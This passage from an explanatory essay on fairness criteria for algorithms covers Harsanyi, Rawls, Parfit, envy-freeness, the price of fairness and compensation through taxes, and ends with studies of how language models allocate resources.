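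Sen raised a deeper objection. The theorem adds up utilities, which describe how good gambles are for a person, and these need not be proportional to welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Two people at 5 have the same total welfare as one person at 10 and another at 0, but their combined utility is 4.47 rather than 3.16. The theorem's sum is then a prioritarian formula.

The theorem therefore links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin flip would either double a person's welfare or wipe it out. If the flip is just as good for that person as keeping what they have, Harsanyi's formula is the plain sum. If turning it down is better, the formula gives priority to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that neutrality about such a flip seems implausible at first. They suggest defending it indirectly, on the grounds that the premises require everyone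 to share one attitude to risk and neutrality is the least arbitrary candidate.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, words like "welfare" did not refer to any one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise using gambles. In her view, Sen's objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Other ways of measuring welfare also rely on assumptions. For example, asking how many years in poor health are worth one in good health assumes that welfare adds up over time.

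But the distinction does matter for an algorithm that adds up dollars or years of life. Harsanyi's theorem supports such a total only if people are neutral about risks to their dollars or years. Suppose a patient is better off with two certain years of life than with an even chance of five years or none. The first two years are then worth more on Harsanyi's scale than the next three combined. The British liver score counts every day of those five years equally, so it does not maximize Harsanyi's sum for patients like this one.

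### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi also asked which society someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A person who maximizes expected utility would choose the society with the highest average utility. Of the three policies in the first section, this person would choose A, which gives them a one-in-three chance each of 10, 6 and 2.

John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different answer. Behind his "veil of ignorance", people choose the basic institutions of their society without knowing their place in it or having any basis for judging how probable each place is. Rawls argued that they should choose the society whose worst position is best, which would lead to policy C. He thought this caution was reasonable if they cared little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum and the alternatives included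 outcomes nobody could accept. He also thought that people must be able to abide by what they agreed to, and that those at the bottom would struggle to accept losses imposed to benefit people already better off.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Someone who looks only at worst cases must stay in New York because the plane could crash and kill them, however unlikely that is. Harsanyi added that people who refuse to use probabilities still assign them implicitly, because always planning for the worst case means acting as if it were almost certain.

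Rawls, who had seen an earlier version of these criticisms, insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin as a standard for distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule, and the flight to Chicago example is an objection only to the rule.

In one of Harsanyi's examples about distribution, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to save only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with the drug. Harsanyi says that maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient. But whoever goes without it dies now, so if we measure welfare by remaining life, the worst-off person has none either way, and the two choices tie under maximin. Leximin, which breaks ties by looking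 at the next-worst-off person, would save the healthy patient. Harsanyi describes leximin in a footnote but does not apply it here.

Harsanyi has a better example, in which a society can pay either for advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or for training that would help a person with a severe learning disability learn to tie shoelaces. The person with the disability is worse off under either option, so maximin always requires the training, no matter how small the benefit or how much the mathematician loses.

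Rawls answered that maximin is for a society's basic institutions, not for small decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", since a country must also decide whether to spend its medical resources on the patients who would benefit most or on the sickest. If Rawls is right, however, an engineer cannot cite his theory to justify applying maximin to taxi trips or chatbot answers. The liver scheme is harder to classify because it selects one patient at a time, but under a national rule.

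Harsanyi did accept maximin as a useful approximation for designing income taxes, because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's welfare.

### Priority without levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. On this view, if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be in one way better. Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*

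Parfit's alternative, the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian sum goes down whenever someone loses and nobody gains, so it never favors levelling down.

Some fairness rules in computer science do favor levelling down. The penalty on unequal driver incomes in the ride-pooling study lowered incomes at every level, and Baumann identifies cases where constraints meant to make algorithms fairer leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. Plain maximin neither favors nor opposes levelling down. It ranks welfare levels of 10, 10 and 5 as equal to levels of 5, 5 and 5, while leximin ranks the first higher.

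Egalitarians such as the philosopher Larry Temkin reply that an outcome can be worse in some way without being worse for anyone. Someone who holds this view can value equality and still think that blinding people to achieve it would be terrible, all things considered.

### When only one person is at risk

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different problem for the priority view in 2009. The following numbers illustrate it. Tess has an illness that will turn out to be mild or severe, with equal probability. Without treatment, her welfare will be 10 if it is mild and 2 if it is severe. She must choose one of two treatments before she knows:

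| | If mild | If severe | Expected welfare | Expected square root of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 10 | 4 | 7.0 | 2.58 |
| Treatment Y | 13 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.51 |

Treatment Y gives Tess more expected welfare, but a doctor who maximizes the expected square root of welfare would give her X, even though the choice affects no one else. If the table instead described two patients, each certain to have a different form of the illness, the doctor would have a good reason to favor the sicker one, because helping one patient more would mean helping the other less. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the priority view overlooks this difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people.

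One reply is to give priority according to each person's expected welfare. The doctor then compares √7.5 with √7 and chooses Y. But when a choice affects several people, the option that ranks higher on this version can be certain to turn out worse by the prioritarian's own standard. Suppose Rosa and Tess can either have 4.9 each for certain or toss a coin, with 10 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The coin gives each an expected welfare of 5, so tossing it ranks higher. Yet whoever wins, the priority-weighted total is √10 + √0 = 3.16, which is less than the √4.9 + √4.9 = 4.43 they would have had without the toss.

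The other main reply is to keep giving priority according to final outcomes and accept that the doctor may sometimes choose X. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve offer an argument for this approach in groups. Before Rosa and Tess toss the coin, we know that one of them will end up with nothing. If we knew which one, we would side with her, so not knowing should make no difference. This is a good argument against the coin toss, but it doesn't help justify X for Tess alone, since nobody else would gain from her loss.

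A prioritarian could also say that X is better for Tess because caution is good for her. Otsuka and Voorhoeve rule out this reply by measuring welfare through choices between gambles, as Harsanyi did. On that scale, the option with the higher expected welfare is better for her by definition.

An algorithm that works with predictions has to give priority by either expected welfare or final outcomes. Suppose one household is certain to have a welfare of 6 next year and another has an even chance of 2 or 10. A program that gives priority by expected welfare treats the two alike. If it gives priority by final outcomes, taking the square root of welfare in each possible outcome, a small gain counts for more in the second household than the same gain in the first.

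### Envy, need and things that can't be split

The economist Duncan Foley introduced the no-envy test in 1967, and Varian later combined it with efficiency. The test doesn't require comparing different people's welfare, but this is less of an advantage if Harsanyi is right that we already make such comparisons whenever we decide which friend needs our time more.

The test would give each woman $5,000 of the city's $10,000, because whoever got less would want the other's share. It would do so even if Tess's disability were ten times as severe. We could widen the test to cover health as well as money, so that Tess may envy Rosa's whole situation, but then perhaps no amount of money would remove her envy.

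The test can also conflict with efficiency. If Rosa and Tess both want the same apartment and cannot share it, take turns or pay each other, the only way to avoid envy is to leave it empty, which is another case of levelling down.

For goods that can't be split, researchers therefore often use a weaker test called envy-freeness up to one good. Tess may envy Rosa's bundle, but ignoring some single item in it must remove her envy. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2019), Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximizing the product of everyone's utilities can always produce a Pareto efficient allocation that passes this test, provided the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

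If Rosa has three of four identical tablets and Tess has one, the product of their utilities is 3. Tess would envy Rosa even if we ignored one of Rosa's tablets. Moving one tablet to Tess lowers Rosa's utility by a third but doubles Tess's, which raises the product to 4. So the split that left Tess this envious did not maximize the product.

The general proof uses the same move. Suppose Tess would envy Rosa's bundle even if we ignored any one item in it. Pick the item in that bundle that costs Rosa least for each unit of value it would bring Tess. Let r be its value to Rosa and t its value to Tess. Let R be what Rosa's bundle is worth to Rosa, S what that same bundle is worth to Tess, and T what Tess's own bundle is worth to her. Giving the item to Tess multiplies the product by

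(1 − r/R) × (1 + t/T)

Because we picked the item with the lowest r/t, r/R is at most t/S. The multiplier is therefore at least (S − t)(T + t) / (S × T), which equals 1 + t(S − T − t) / (S × T). Tess's envy means S is greater than T + t, so the multiplier is above 1 and the product rises.

Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of logarithms, so this rule is also the prioritarian criterion with g = 1. Doubling all of Tess's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, which is why the rule doesn't need a common scale. For the same reason, it gives Tess no extra money for her disability.

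The weaker test can also allow a lot of envy. If the goods are an apartment and a bicycle, giving Rosa the apartment and Tess the bicycle passes the test, because the apartment is a single item.

### How much fairness can cost

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis worked out how much total welfare a fairness criterion can sacrifice in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). For n parties, the loss is at most

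- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness, which in this setting means maximizing the product of utilities

| Number of parties | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The example of a community hall that can hold one activity at a time shows where the formulas come from. Of its n members, k want dancing, and each of the others wants an activity that nobody else likes. Each member's welfare is the fraction of the time that the hall is used for their activity. Total welfare is highest when the hall is always used for dancing, which gives a total of k.

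Maximin gives all n − k + 1 activities equal time, so the total is n/(n − k + 1). The proportional loss is greatest when k is (n + 1)/2, and substituting this value into the total gives the first formula. With nine members and five dancers, the total falls from 5 to 1.8, a loss of 64%.

Proportional fairness gives dancing k/n of the time and every other activity 1/n. The percentage loss in total welfare is greatest when k is √n. With nine members and three dancers, the total falls from 3 to 1.67, a loss of 44%. Dancing gets a third of the time, compared with a seventh under maximin, because the product of members' welfare depends on how many people benefit.

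The bounds assume that the parties can mix any of the options, as the members do by dividing up the hall's time, and that the best possible outcome is worth the same to everyone. The second assumption fails for Rosa and Tess, since all $10,000 would be worth twice as much to Rosa as to Tess. Maximin reduces their total by 20%, well above the two-party limit of 11.1%. If an hour of some resource were worth 100 to one person and 1 to another, maximin would reduce the total by 98%.

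Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. For 2,000 parties, the maximin formula allows a loss of 99.8%, but in the simulation of 2,000 New York taxis, even the strictest floor for the lowest-paid driver caused almost no loss. The size of the loss depends on how often helping one person gets in the way of helping many others.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, also consider how to design an objective that balances the two aims, and the Atkinson function is one option. In examples like the hall, the share of total welfare that remains in the worst case shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−g/(g+1)). When n is large, raising g from 0 to 1 therefore reduces this share more than raising it from 1 to any higher value, up to a constant factor.

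### Maximize the total and let taxes do the rest

Many economists would avoid this trade-off by having each program maximize the total and leaving redistribution to the tax system. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued for this in 1979, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a similar argument about legal rules in 1994. Suppose a city can choose between two programs, with benefits in dollars per person and equal numbers of richer and poorer residents:

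| | Richer residents | Poorer residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that favors the poor | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Program with the largest total | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Largest total, plus a tax of 25 on the rich, paid to the poor | 75 | 45 | 120 |

Both groups do better in the last row than in the first. The program that favors the poor discourages people from earning more just as much as the tax does, because a richer resident comes out 30 ahead of a poorer one in both rows, but the program also wastes 10.

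This argument is strong if the tax follows. If it doesn't, the poor get 20 instead of 40. A poor resident who cares only about the expected benefit should support the program with the largest total only if the chance of compensation is above 80%. The people who design an algorithm usually have no power over taxes, and legislatures do not revise the tax code each time an algorithm changes.

John Hicks suggested that losers might not need compensation each time, because someone who loses from one efficient decision will probably gain from others. This could be true if losses fall roughly at random. It is less convincing if many AI systems learn from similar data and repeatedly disadvantage the same people.

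The tax argument also works only if the people who need compensation can be identified by their income. An income tax cannot distinguish drivers who work long hours from others who earn the same, and it cannot compensate Tess for her disability unless it includes a separate allowance. Nor can it restore the years of life lost by a patient who died waiting for a liver.

### What people choose for an AI

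In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer approximated a veil of ignorance by asking small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. Most groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose maximin.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They ran five studies with a total of 2,508 participants. In one version, the participant and three computer players gathered wood, some in dense forest and others where trees were sparse. An AI assistant could either raise the group's total by helping those in dense forest or help the players who were worst off. Some participants chose the assistant's principle without knowing which position they would have, while others knew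 their position when they chose.

People who did not know their own position were more likely to have the AI help the worst off. They were also more likely to explain their choice in terms of fairness, and to stand by it after they learned their position and could have gained by changing it. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the difference.

This is evidence that people behind the veil do not simply maximize their own expected payoff, as they do in Harsanyi's model. Harsanyi's argument is about how a rational person should choose, so this evidence does not refute it. A moderate prioritarian would also often help the worst off, so the result is not evidence for strict maximin. The two choices did not include an average with a guaranteed minimum, the favorite in the earlier experiments.

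### How language models divide resources

A language model can also act as the allocator, and its tendencies then affect who gets what even if nobody has chosen a criterion. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna tested several models on problems that researchers had previously given to people. The models' allocations did not match human preferences well. When a problem included money that could offset an unequal division of goods, the models failed to use it to reduce inequality. Some did much better when choosing from a list of allocations than when constructing one, which suggests that the poor results came partly from difficulty finding a fair allocation rather than from giving fairness too little weight.

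*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests 20 models in a longer simulation, where each model repeatedly assigns tasks to recipients with different abilities. Giving more work to the most productive recipients raises the overall return but makes the distribution less equal. Most models favored the overall return and accepted severe inequality. Their general ability in conversation poorly predicted how well they balanced return and equality.

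The models' choices were also easy to shift, for instance by limiting the length of their answers or adding social pressure to the prompt. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the tendency to favor total welfare may no longer hold. A developer who wants a model to follow a given criterion would still do well to state it in the instructions, have ordinary software compute the allocation where possible, and check whether rewording the request changes who gets what.
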